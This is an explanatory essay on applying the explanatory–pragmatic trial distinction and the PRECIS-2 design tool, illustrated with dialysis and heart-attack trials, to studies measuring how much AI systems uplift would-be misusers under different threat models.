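# Pragmatic and explanatory trial design in studies of AI misuse uplift

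## Uplift studies and the two purposes of a trial

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers who study misuse choose a task that stands in for a harmful one, such as breaking into a practice computer network or doing harmless laboratory work that resembles a step towards a biological weapon. They give one group of participants the AI system, leave a comparison group with ordinary resources such as internet search, and score both groups on the same task. The uplift is the AI group's score minus the comparison group's score, so it can be zero or negative.

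The method comes largely from medicine, where researchers distinguish two purposes a trial can have. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can have an effect under favourable, controlled conditions. A pragmatic trial measures the effect under the conditions in which people would use the treatment, in order to inform a practical decision. Researchers designing an uplift study must choose between the same two purposes. They can measure how much an AI system helps a capable, well-supported person, or how much it would help the kind of person likely to misuse it, and there is no reason to expect the two results to be the same.

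### Why developers and governments run uplift studies

Most tests of AI systems leave out the human user. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A model can do well on one and still give little uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask it or because a search engine would have supplied the same answers. In red-teaming, people interact with the system and probe it for dangerous behaviour, but there is usually no comparison group to show what they could have done without it. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) say these gaps are why AI developers, governments and international bodies are interested in uplift studies, whose results they use in decisions about releasing, governing and safeguarding new systems.

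The same authors interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six of the studies dealt with biology, and seven aimed at least in part to gauge worst-case misuse. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are a better guide to how outside researchers run these studies than to how developers do.

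A misuse study needs a threat model, a statement of who might misuse an AI system, for what purpose, and with what skills, resources and time. It might describe a single person with some undergraduate biology, a small budget and several months, or a funded group that already employs specialists. The participants stand in for the target user, the kind of person the threat model describes. A different threat model changes whom the researchers should recruit, how long the work should last and what the comparison group should have access to. A large uplift for students is weak evidence about specialists, who may need no help with the steps on which students fail.

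### What randomization can establish

Suppose researchers compared people who already use AI in their laboratory work with people who do not. The AI users might be younger, better trained or more motivated, and any of these differences could explain better results. Assigning access to AI at random removes that explanation.

The logic is easiest to see with two possible results for each participant: the score the person would get with the AI system, and the score the same person would get without it. The uplift for that person is the difference, and nobody can observe it, because each person does the task under only one condition. The average is within reach, though. If chance alone decides who gets access, the comparison group's average score is an unbiased estimate of what the AI group would have scored without AI, so that

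average uplift = average score with AI − average score without AI

can be estimated from two different groups of people. This works even for characteristics that the researchers never thought to measure. It works only on average, however. In a study of 110 people, with about 55 in each group, one group can easily end up somewhat more skilled by luck, and the result needs a margin of error to allow for that.

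The argument also assumes that everyone in the AI group receives the same thing and that nobody in the comparison group receives it. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for AI than for drugs. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, although it was nominally the same model. Another expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably could not get the drug. When members of the comparison group use AI against the study's rules, this is called contamination, and where AI helps, it makes the measured uplift too small.

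Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions behind a causal claim hold within the study. Contamination reduces it, and so does a model that differs from one participant to the next. External validity is the extent to which a sound result carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. Randomization greatly improves internal validity but not external validity, so the results of even a perfectly randomized study of biology students may not hold for other people.

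### Schwartz and Lellouch's two attitudes

In 1966 Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, pointed out that cancer researchers were running trials for two different reasons. Some wanted to know whether a drug had enough promise to deserve further testing, and others wanted to know how to treat their next patient. In the early years of randomized trials, a fair comparison between treatments had seemed to be their obvious purpose.

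The French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1965) drew a related contrast, between a "research" attitude and a pragmatic one, in *Attitude de recherche ou attitude pragmatique dans la formulation d'un problème*. The English names that lasted came from *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967).

*The differences and overlaps between ‘explanatory’ and ‘pragmatic’ controlled trials* (Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the two definitions. The explanatory approach is "aimed at understanding". It compares treatments with strict and usually simple definitions, judges them by biologically meaningful measures, and uses the patients most likely to reveal a difference if one exists. The pragmatic approach is "aimed at decision", that is, at deciding which treatment to prefer. It allows for flexible treatment, other care given alongside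 it, and patients who withdraw. Its measures reflect patients' interests and costs in the widest sense, and its patients are those to whom the conclusions will apply.

Explanatory and pragmatic researchers therefore plan their trials in a different order. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, an essay by the trialist Merrick Zwarenstein in the James Lind Library, quotes a passage in which the two statisticians say that an explanatory researcher fixes the treatments and then looks for patients to suit them, while a pragmatic researcher fixes the patients and fits the treatments to them. In an AI study, the explanatory researcher would start from the system and recruit people who can get the most from it, while the pragmatic researcher would start from the target user and provide whatever access that person would have. An attacker will not volunteer for a study, so even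 the most pragmatic design has to use stand-ins.

### The radiotherapy example

The 1967 paper opens with a hypothetical trial for a cancer that doctors normally treat with radiotherapy. A new drug may make the tumour more sensitive to radiation, but patients must take it for 30 days before radiotherapy begins. The researchers have to decide when the comparison patients should start radiotherapy.

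If the aim is to learn whether the drug sensitizes tumours, the comparison patients should also wait 30 days without active treatment, so that both groups begin radiotherapy on day 31 and differ only in whether they received the drug. If the aim is to decide how to treat patients, the comparison patients should begin radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would make them wait without a reason. Any harm from the delay then counts against the new treatment.

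Invented survival rates show how far apart the answers can be.

| Group | First 30 days | Radiotherapy begins | Invented survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Sensitizing drug | Day 31 | 58% |
| Waiting | No active treatment | Day 31 | 50% |
| Immediate | Radiotherapy | Day 1 | 60% |

The explanatory trial compares the drug group with the waiting group and finds a gain of 8 percentage points: the drug works. The pragmatic trial compares the drug group with the immediate group and finds a loss of 2 points: doctors should not adopt the new regimen. Both findings are correct. The gap between them is the harm done by waiting, since

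drug − immediate = (drug − waiting) − (immediate − waiting)

which here is 8 − 10 = −2.

The same arithmetic explains why, according to the 1967 paper, an explanatory trial always answers the scientific question but answers the practical one only for some results, while a pragmatic trial always answers the practical question but only sometimes the scientific one. This assumes that waiting never helps. If the explanatory trial finds no benefit from the drug, the practical question is settled too, because a useless drug cannot make up for a delay. If it finds a benefit, the doctor still has to know whether the benefit outweighs the delay. A pragmatic trial that favours the new regimen also settles the scientific question, because only a working drug could have overcome the delay. If the trial goes against the regimen, it remains unclear whether the drug failed or the delay cancelled its effect.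 Glasziou and colleagues note that a trial with all three groups would answer both questions, though researchers would have to justify the ethics of making patients wait.

Training participants in an uplift study raises the same issue as the waiting period. Suppose the researchers give the AI group a two-hour lesson in using the model. To isolate the AI system's contribution, they should give the comparison group an equally long lesson in searching the scientific literature, so that both groups receive the same amount of coaching and attention. If they want to know what a person with the model and some instruction could do that the same person could not do today, the comparison group should get no lesson. A three-group design that includes both comparison groups is much easier to justify here than in cancer treatment, because the extra lesson does not harm participants.

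Participants' beliefs raise the same choice. In an explanatory drug trial, the comparison patients take a placebo, an inert imitation of the drug, so that belief in the treatment affects both groups equally. In a pragmatic trial, as the James Lind Library essay explains, that belief counts as part of the treatment, because patients in ordinary care have it too. Participants given an AI system know they have it, and no convincing placebo exists. Their confidence in it may make them try harder or persist longer. Paskov and colleagues leave it to the researcher whether to treat this as a distortion or a feature of realistic AI use. For a misuse study, the second option seems better, because an attacker with a chatbot would presumably gain the same confidence, but the result then reflects that confidence as well as the model's knowledge.

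The two attitudes also differ on what counts as an error. Conventional statistical methods limit the risk of declaring a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does. The two statisticians held that the only error that matters in a pragmatic trial is recommending the worse treatment, since choosing either of two equally good treatments does no harm. On this view, a trial could use fewer than half the usual number of patients. Trialists never took up the idea, and Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, calls the model behind it over-simplistic, since doctors seldom change a treatment at once because one trial slightly favoured another. The model also fits AI release decisions badly, because wrongly releasing a dangerous system and wrongly holding back a harmless one do very different amounts of harm, and a regulator will want to know the size of an uplift as well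 as its direction.

### Efficacy, effectiveness and validity

An explanatory trial estimates efficacy, which is the effect of an intervention under ideal conditions, and a pragmatic trial estimates effectiveness, which is its effect in ordinary use. These meanings took time to settle. Armitage credits the pair of words to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, but the history of terms that Glasziou and colleagues compiled lists Cochrane's "effectiveness" as the explanatory term and "efficiency" as the pragmatic one. By 1978 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was using efficacy in its modern sense, defining it by "ideal conditions of use".

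Efficacy and effectiveness are effects that a study is designed to measure, while validity describes how far to trust a claim about them. People easily confuse efficacy with internal validity, and effectiveness with external validity, because explanatory trials tend to be tightly controlled and pragmatic trials tend to resemble real life. An uplift study with skilled users, expert coaching and a quiet laboratory is designed to measure efficacy, but its internal validity is still poor if half the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot. A study of novices working at home for two months is designed to measure effectiveness, and its internal validity can be excellent if the randomization is sound and few participants break the rules. A lifelike setting doesn't guarantee external validity, because a result for novices using one year's model may not hold for the next year's model, or for novices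 who have had another year of practice with AI.

In practice the two pairs affect each other, which may be why people confuse them. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off in which longer, more lifelike studies gave participants more chances to share methods across groups or use forbidden tools. Short, controlled sessions protected the causal claim but were less realistic.

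In 1986, separate teams reported two large trials of the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, given after a heart attack. The James Lind Library essay compares them. The more explanatory trial, ISAM, enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals. It excluded people over 75, accepted patients only within six hours of their first symptoms, and gave the comparison group a matching placebo infusion. The more pragmatic trial, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90 per cent of all such units in Italy. It used no placebo, accepted patients up to 12 hours after their symptoms began, and left the rest of their care to each hospital. In GISSI, 10.7 per cent of patients who received the drug died within 21 days, compared with 13 per cent of the others. ISAM found no statistically significant difference in deaths over the same period, but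 it did find a benefit on a blood marker of heart muscle damage.

Zwarenstein, a leading advocate of pragmatic trials, concludes that GISSI may well have changed practice worldwide and that ISAM contributed little to that change. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pragmatic design, because GISSI had about seven times as many patients. A trial of that size can detect a difference in deaths that a smaller one will miss, whether it is pragmatic or explanatory. But GISSI was that large partly because it was pragmatic. Its simple entry rules and minimal data collection made it possible to enrol patients in nearly every unit in the country.

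### Why the distinction is a continuum

Neither streptokinase trial was purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. ISAM had the placebo and narrow entry rules of an explanatory trial, but its main outcome was death, which matters directly to patients and doctors. GISSI was more pragmatic, but it randomized only 37 per cent of the heart-attack patients admitted to its hospitals, mostly because the others arrived too late or could not safely take the drug. Designing a trial involves many separate decisions about participants, treatment, setting and measurement, and each can be more explanatory or more pragmatic.

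The 1967 paper begins with "two radically different kinds of problem" but ends by acknowledging that most real problems contain elements of both. Armitage thought it more realistic to say the two attitudes compete within any one trial, because researchers hope to learn about mechanisms and compare practical strategies with the same patients. This is sometimes possible, and a large sample, for example, serves both aims. Glasziou and colleagues think outright conflict, as in the radiotherapy example, is rare, and suggest that researchers can often place a small explanatory study inside a larger pragmatic one. Trialists can now use PRECIS-2 to rate nine design choices separately, from very explanatory to very pragmatic.

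Being more pragmatic does not in itself make a study better. In *The importance of decision intent within descriptions of pragmatic trials*, Nicholls, Zwarenstein and colleagues criticize the habit of scoring finished trials and classifying them as either pragmatic or explanatory. They want researchers to name the decision a trial should inform and judge each design choice by how well it serves that decision. Their example is a trial of vaccine schedules that measures antibodies in the blood. Antibody levels are an explanatory kind of outcome, but they are the right outcome for a practical decision if health officials base their policy on them.

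Researchers running uplift studies need to state which decision the study will inform, because ordinary use of AI systems keeps changing. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well users perform a task with AI now with how well they would perform if a developer released the model and they spent the next few years getting better with it. A study of typical novices with no training is a pragmatic way to measure present performance, but it may underestimate what users could do in the future. A study with trained participants and good support looks explanatory by today's standards, but it could come closer to the conditions the developer has to worry about.

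## The nine design choices in PRECIS-2

Researchers who want to inform a practical decision often design a more explanatory trial than the decision requires, largely out of habit. Schwartz and Lellouch noticed this in the 1960s. Between 2005 and 2008, an international group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed a tool to help designers catch the mismatch before a trial begins. They published it in 2009 as the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary, or PRECIS.

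The first version of PRECIS had ten domains, or aspects of a trial's design, which *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel* lists. Six were eligibility, follow-up, primary outcome, analysis, participants' compliance and practitioners' adherence to the protocol. The other four were flexibility and practitioner expertise, each judged once for the treatment under test and once for the comparison treatment. Other researchers had cited PRECIS more than 300 times by the end of 2014, but they complained that it had no rating scale, that some domains overlapped and that it came with too little guidance.

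Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) revised PRECIS in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, after surveying researchers who had cited the original, holding a meeting in Toronto and trying out drafts on 19 trialists. PRECIS-2 has nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), with 3 meaning equally explanatory and pragmatic. The developers separated setting from eligibility, added recruitment and organisation, and dropped the two domains about the comparison treatment.

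A design team using PRECIS-2 first states whether its aim is explanatory or pragmatic, then makes a provisional choice in each domain, scores the choices, and checks the scores against the aim. If the scores don't fit the aim, the team changes the design and scores it again. Members who are unsure about a domain leave it blank, and wide disagreement about a domain is a sign that the team should discuss it further.

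### The domains applied to two dialysis trials

The standard for most of the scores is usual care, meaning the care patients would ordinarily receive where the results will apply. The table condenses the guidance from Loudon and colleagues.

| Domain | Question | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are participants to the people who would get the treatment in usual care? | Many exclusions, such as people unlikely to comply or respond | Anyone who would be a candidate in usual care |
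| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | Advertising, invitation letters, payments | Enrolling people who come to ordinary clinics anyway |
| Setting | How different is the trial's setting from the usual one? | A single centre, or only specialist centres | The same kinds of places in which the results will apply |
| Organisation | How different are the staff, expertise and resources? | Extra staff, training or equipment | Existing staff and resources |
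| Flexibility (delivery) | How much freedom do providers have, compared with usual care? | A strict protocol, with checks on providers | Providers settle the details themselves |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard does the trial press participants to keep to the treatment, compared with usual care? | Close monitoring, and removal of people who do not comply | No more than the usual encouragement |
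| Follow-up | How much more closely does the trial observe participants than usual care would? | Frequent or long visits and much extra data | No extra contact, or routine records alone |
| Primary outcome | How relevant is the main outcome to participants? | A surrogate, such as a blood test | An event of obvious importance to patients |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data does the main analysis include? | Only people who complied, or groups sorted by treatment received | All available data, with everyone in the group assigned at random |

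*PRECIS-2 Case Study*, by Zwarenstein, Al-Jaishi and Garg, applies the tool to two trials of haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Both trials tested whether adjusting the temperature of the dialysis fluid to each patient protects the heart. The pragmatic trial, MyTEMP, ran from 2017 to 2021 in 84 dialysis centres in Ontario and covered 15,413 patients. It compared a policy of personalized temperatures with a standard temperature of 36.5°C. Centres set fluid temperature by policy, so the researchers randomized centres instead of patients. In the explanatory trial, researchers randomized 73 patients in Nottingham, England, and looked for changes in the structure and function of the heart.

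MyTEMP would score 5 or close to it for eligibility. It included every patient at the participating centres who did not opt out, and about 9,400 of them entered after the trial had begun. The Nottingham researchers accepted only people who had started dialysis within the previous 180 days. They excluded anyone who was pregnant, had the most severe grade of heart failure or could not tolerate an MRI scan. Including patients at low risk of heart trouble shrank the effect in MyTEMP, so the trial needed a larger sample. Narrow entry rules do not always lower the score, however. Doctors usually confirm myotonic dystrophy type 1, a rare muscle disease, with a genetic test, so a trial that requires the test follows normal practice. Excluding people whom the treatment would endanger does not lower the score either, since they would not receive it in usual care.

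Recruitment needs its own score because two trials with the same entry rules can end up with different people. In a British asthma trial, researchers at 53 general practices first looked for patients by postal questionnaire. The people who replied may have been healthier and more motivated than those who turn up at a clinic. Loudon and colleagues give this method a 2, and raise the score to 3 once the researchers began enrolling patients at ordinary appointments. In MyTEMP, each centre's medical director agreed to take part, and posters and a newsletter told patients they could opt out, so the researchers did not have to search for patients. That is a 5 for recruiting patients, but a rater could also ask how the researchers persuaded the centres. *Comments, suggestions, and criticisms of the Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2* (2024), a review of published remarks on the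 tool, reports concerns about scoring eligibility and recruitment in trials that randomize whole clinics.

The setting score depends on where people will use the results. A trial in a country's most specialised intensive care units scores 5 if its designers want to guide those units, and lower if they want to guide every intensive care unit. MyTEMP, which had 84 centres, would score 5 for a decision about dialysis in Ontario, but a health ministry in a country with a different health system or a poorer population should score it lower. The Nottingham trial, whose patients came from one city, would score low for any decision beyond that city.

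The two trials also differ on organisation. The Nottingham trial needed a particular thermometer, trained research staff, MRI scans and dialysis machines that staff could adjust in steps of a tenth of a degree. MyTEMP required no special expertise or equipment, although nurses were trained in the new temperature policy. Brief training need not lower the score. *Effectiveness of Iodophor vs Chlorhexidine Solutions for Surgical Site Infections* gives its own PREP-IT trials of antiseptics for fracture surgery a 5 despite a planned short training session, because hospitals hold one for any new product. Resources also don't count against the score if the treatment cannot work without them and the protocol describes them as part of it. This rule is reasonable, but it gives designers some room to improve their score by redefining the treatment.

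Flexibility of delivery is how much freedom providers have in how they give the intervention. MyTEMP's staff could set the fluid anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 degrees below the patient's body temperature, using whatever machines the centre already had, and the treating physician could change the setting. MyTEMP would score 4 or 5, since it still prescribed a range. The Nottingham protocol specified the machines and thermometers and relied on research nurses. Loudon and colleagues would also give a lower score to a trial that restricted patients' other treatments, particularly if the aim was to stop those treatments from diluting the effect.

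Flexibility of adherence concerns the people receiving the treatment. A strict trial might withdraw patients who miss two therapy sessions in a row, or screen out unreliable ones before it starts. In Nottingham, research staff held regular check-ups and feedback sessions. MyTEMP's researchers had no contact with patients. To estimate adherence without enforcing it, they asked each centre to pick 15 patients at random every month and record the temperature for one session. The score would therefore stay near 5. The team leaves this domain blank for a treatment such as a single operation, because patients have nothing to adhere to afterwards.

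Extra contact with patients lowers the follow-up score, because it may change how they behave or how doctors treat them. A long study can be as pragmatic as a short one. MyTEMP followed some patients for up to four years and would still score 5, because it drew its data from large administrative databases. The Nottingham trial lasted only a year for each patient, but its scans and close supervision went well beyond usual care.

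For the primary outcome, Zwarenstein and colleagues give MyTEMP a 5 and the Nottingham trial a 1. The Nottingham trial measured the change in ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. This is a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcomes patients care about. MyTEMP counted deaths from heart disease together with hospital admissions for heart attack, stroke or heart failure. The 5 is slightly generous, because the 2015 guidance lowers the score for an outcome that combines events of unequal importance to patients, and death matters more to most patients than a hospital admission.

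Both trials score high for analysis because they used intention-to-treat, which keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. But the Nottingham trial had much less complete data. It measured the final result for only 44 of its 73 patients, so nearly 40 per cent of the outcome data was missing. The analysis included 54 patients, and the researchers estimated the results for 10 of them. In MyTEMP, patients dropped out of the records mainly by leaving Ontario, which less than 0.5 per cent of the population does each year. Missing data does not by itself lower a PRECIS-2 score, because it makes any trial less certain, whether explanatory or pragmatic.

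### Why the scores form a wheel

The team marks its scores on a wheel with nine spokes, from 1 near the hub to 5 at the rim. A thoroughly pragmatic trial makes a large circle. The Nottingham trial would make a small shape around the hub with a spike on the primary analysis spoke. The team can use the shape to find the one or two choices that don't match the others and decide whether it has a good reason for them.

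Adding up the scores loses this information. Suppose one trial scores 5 on eligibility, recruitment and setting, 1 on organisation and both kinds of flexibility, and 3 on the rest, while another trial swaps the 5s and the 1s. Both total 27 out of 45, but the first tests exceptional care in ordinary patients, and the second tests ordinary care in hand-picked patients.

A total also treats every domain as equally important. Nicholls and colleagues object that nobody knows how much weight each domain deserves, and that the right weights may depend on the decision. Researchers who average the nine scores to sort trials into categories have chosen different cut-offs without clear reasons for any of them. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* describes a version of the original ten-domain tool in which a total of 15 or less suggests an explanatory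 trial and 36 or more a pragmatic one. It wrongly gives the possible range as 0 to 50; the minimum is 10, because each domain scores at least 1. Zwarenstein, Thorpe and colleagues, who developed the tool, prefer not to label whole trials in *PRECIS-2 for retrospective assessment of RCTs in systematic reviews*, but the same article explains how to adjust a "total PRECIS-2 score" when some domains are blank.

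A high score means that a trial resembles usual care, which may or may not be what the researchers need. Researchers who wanted to know whether cooler fluid affects the heart at all would have been wise to scan 73 patients before asking 84 centres to change their policy. A pragmatic trial may also need a low score on some design choices for legal or practical reasons, or because of its purpose, as with the vaccine trials that measure antibodies.

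This is why the first step is to state what the trial is for. Until the designers say whose decision they hope to inform, "usual care" has no fixed meaning and most of the questions in the table cannot be answered. Nicholls and colleagues also recommend publishing the table that accompanies the wheel, in which the designers give a reason for each choice. They consider it far more informative than the scores because readers can check each reason against the decision at hand.

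### How well raters agree

The developers tested the finished tool in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2017). They recruited 19 experienced trialists from seven countries and sent each of them up to 15 protocols for trials of drugs, therapies and education programmes. The trialists worked alone and had not designed the trials they rated.

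The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when real differences between trials account for nearly all the variation in scores, and close to 0 when the raters' disagreements are much larger than those differences. The main results come from 12 raters who scored the same 10 protocols. Seven of the nine domains had coefficients above 0.65, with eligibility highest at 0.89. The coefficient was 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for flexibility of adherence, both with very wide margins of error, and raters said the protocols often gave too little information about these two domains. Among the seven raters who scored all 15 protocols, the coefficients fell to 0.24 for flexibility of adherence and 0.44 for primary outcome.

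These figures appear to describe the reliability of the whole panel's average score. One of the published confidence intervals reaches down to −0.54, which would be impossible for the coefficient of a single rater in a panel of seven. If so, the standard formula for getting from a panel to one of its members is

reliability of one rater = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

where R is the panel's coefficient and k is the number of raters. For eligibility, the panel's 0.89 becomes about 0.40, and for primary outcome 0.66 becomes about 0.14. A dozen raters can together place a trial fairly dependably, but most teams that score published trials have only one or two.

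In the same study, the researchers tested whether the scores could distinguish pragmatic trials from explanatory ones. Two of the developers classified the 15 trials by their own judgment, agreeing on 12 before they discussed the rest. The researchers then calculated, for each domain, how often a trial from the pragmatic group would outrank one from the explanatory group, with 0.5 expected by chance. The results ranged from 0.57 for organisation to 0.75 for primary outcome. All nine confidence intervals include 0.5, so 15 trials were too few to rule out chance for any domain, although the abstract describes all nine as better than chance.

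Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025) had less encouraging results in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*. They randomly selected 30 trials from those that cite PRECIS-2. Two pairs of trained reviewers, each pair made up of a clinician and a methodologist, scored every trial individually, and then each pair agreed on a joint score. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The highest values within pairs were 0.33 for follow-up and 0.32 for analysis. Discussion did not improve agreement, since the joint scores of the two pairs agreed no better than the scores of two individuals.

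Agreement rose above 70 per cent in eight of the nine domains when the researchers counted scores within one point of each other as a match. This test is lenient, because two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would land within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time, and more often if both favoured the upper, pragmatic end of the scale. Most of the 30 trials were largely pragmatic, which also makes the low kappas look somewhat worse than they are, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the cases are alike. Willis and colleagues suggest a three-point scale for scoring published trials.

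Neither study tested the tool as it was meant to be used, by a team designing its own trial. Such a team knows its plans in detail and can argue about them. In a small study of the original PRECIS, described in the 2017 paper, seven members of a trial team scored their own design, and the average spread of their scores fell from 1.16 points to 0.61 after discussion. The members had moved closer to a common view, but an outsider might still score the trial differently.

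Most published uses of the PRECIS tools are for something other than designing a trial. Tolppa, Hussaini and colleagues found this in 39 of the 40 articles they reviewed from low- and middle-income countries in *Use of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary tool*. Reviewers who score a finished trial often lack the information they need, and may not know what decision its designers meant it to inform. The developers used to advise these reviewers to enter a 3 wherever a report was unclear, but they have since accepted that this pulls scores towards the middle and now recommend leaving the score blank. The scores are best used to show a reader where to look in a trial's design, and a one-point difference between two published trials means very little.

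### The comparison group and blinding

PRECIS-2 measures only how well a trial's results would apply in practice. It has no domain for how the researchers randomized participants or whether the trial was large enough, so designers need other tools for those questions.

PRECIS-2 also has no domain for the comparison group. The original PRECIS had two, and the developers tested a draft of PRECIS-2 with a domain called "Organisation – comparison" but removed it to keep the tool simple. They assumed that a trial would have two groups, one of them receiving usual care with no changes. If the comparison group gets something else, the guidance is to score each group separately, and the scores may differ on organisation and the two kinds of flexibility. This covers how the researchers deliver the comparison treatment but not whether they chose the right one. The Nottingham trial compared personalized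 temperatures with 37°C, and MyTEMP compared them with 36.5°C. A warmer comparison makes the contrast with cooled fluid larger, but no domain records this. This is a serious gap for an uplift study, because its result is a difference between two groups.

Blinding, or keeping participants, providers or assessors from knowing who received which treatment, is also missing. PRECIS-2 covers it only indirectly, through its advice that pragmatic trials compare a treatment with usual care, which leaves no role for a placebo. Rafael Dal-Ré and two colleagues proposed in 2020 that any trial with a placebo or blinded participants should count as fully explanatory, whatever its other features. Zwarenstein and colleagues disagreed. A health service might be deciding whether to pay for an expensive new treatment for a minor condition, when the risks are unknown and patients report their own symptoms. It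 may reasonably want to know whether the benefit is more than the effect of patients' belief in the treatment, and a placebo-controlled trial would help it decide.

They did accept that the tool should record the information, and proposed a tenth domain. At its pragmatic end, the comparison group would receive the usual mix of care in the trial's setting. At its explanatory end, the group would receive a placebo, and both participants and providers would be blinded. Blinding an assessor who does not interfere with participants would count as pragmatic, since it does not alter anyone's care. The 2024 review found 89 articles with substantive comments on PRECIS-2. Proposed additions included domains for the comparison group and for blinding. The review also found demand for more guidance on scoring explanatory choices. The reviewers collected these comments to prepare a revision, PRECIS-3.

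## What counts as realistic when the user would be an attacker

PRECIS-2 compares each design choice with usual care, which the designers of a medical trial can learn about by visiting clinics, asking doctors or reading prescribing records. Researchers who study misuse have nothing similar to observe, because attacks are rare, attackers hide what they do, and nobody has yet had the chance to misuse an unreleased system. An uplift study therefore needs another standard of realism, and the natural candidate is the threat model.

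### The threat model in place of usual care

Trial designers use PRECIS-2 to judge how far a trial departs from usual care. The designer of an uplift study can instead judge how far the study departs from the misuse described in the threat model. This fits the tool's logic, because Loudon and colleagues define pragmatism as "only a close matching" between the care given in a trial and that given where its results will be applied. They also accept that a trial may be more applicable for some readers than for others.

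A study needs a more specific description of the attacker than "a malicious novice". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, level of organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. The list comes from a review of earlier analyses of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All six attributes are capacities, so the study's designers also have to specify the attacker's goal, which sets the task, and the attacker's determination, which affects how long a person keeps trying after a failure.

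In a medical trial, usual care is the standard for judging how the researchers deliver the new treatment, and it is normally also what the comparison group receives. A threat model has to cover both roles, so it should describe how the attacker would use the AI system and what the same attacker would do without it. The second description matters because an attacker who could ask a knowledgeable friend has less to gain from a chatbot than one who has only a search engine.

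Attackers also differ from patients in ways that make the standard harder to write. Unlike patients, who mostly take the treatment their doctor offers, an attacker can look for an easier route. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the routes a study left out. A health service mainly wants to know the average effect on its patients, whereas decisions about misuse often depend on rare events. If one attacker in a hundred would succeed, the risk can still be serious even though the typical attacker would fail. The threat model should therefore state whether the target user is typical of some population or among its most able members.

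### One trial and three threat models

The following three threat models are invented. A lone novice has studied a little undergraduate biology and has ordinary experience with chatbots, modest savings, no laboratory and several months to spare. A trained biologist has a graduate degree, years of practical experience, a job in a laboratory and a few colleagues to ask for advice. A funded group has specialists in several fields, its own premises, a large budget, several years, and staff who can build software around an AI model.

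*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the comparison group had the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but were not allowed to ask anyone for technical help. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the comparison group completed the core sequence of tasks. The trial found no significant uplift on that measure, but with so few successes it could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

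If the attacker is a lone novice, the participants are a close match, and the trial would score 4 or 5 for eligibility. It would score about 1 for organisation, because the researchers supplied equipment and materials that a lone novice would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory on their own.

If the attacker is a trained biologist, organisation rises to 4 or 5 because such a person normally works in a well-equipped laboratory. Eligibility falls to 1 because undergraduates with no more than two weeks of practical experience are poor stand-ins. The ban on outside help also becomes less realistic, because a working biologist has colleagues. A funded group could plausibly have such a laboratory too, but its staff would be more experienced than the participants and would divide up the work instead of working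 alone.

A trial can score low because its participants are better off than the target user or because they are worse off. If the target user is a funded group, a trial of novices working alone is unrealistic without being explanatory, because the novices have much less favourable conditions. PRECIS-2 makes little allowance for this, because medical researchers who depart from usual care generally do so to give the treatment a better chance. Designers of uplift studies should therefore note, beside each low score, whether their participants are better or worse off than the target user.

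The same trial can be pragmatic for one threat model and explanatory for another. Suppose researchers recruited specialists and gave them an excellent laboratory and expert help in using AI. The trial would be pragmatic for a group that could buy all of this. For a lone novice it would be explanatory, because it would measure what AI can add once most other obstacles are gone. Better conditions do not guarantee a larger uplift, though, because specialists may complete the task without AI, leaving little room for improvement.

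Some studies include more than one kind of target user. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave both biology experts and students at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Researchers can score a study like this separately for each target user.

Choosing a threat model is harder than scoring a trial against one. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Hong and colleagues chose the wrong target user. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that pursued biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Experts would also benefit from a better model before novices did, so a regulator who waited for novices to succeed would get the warning late.

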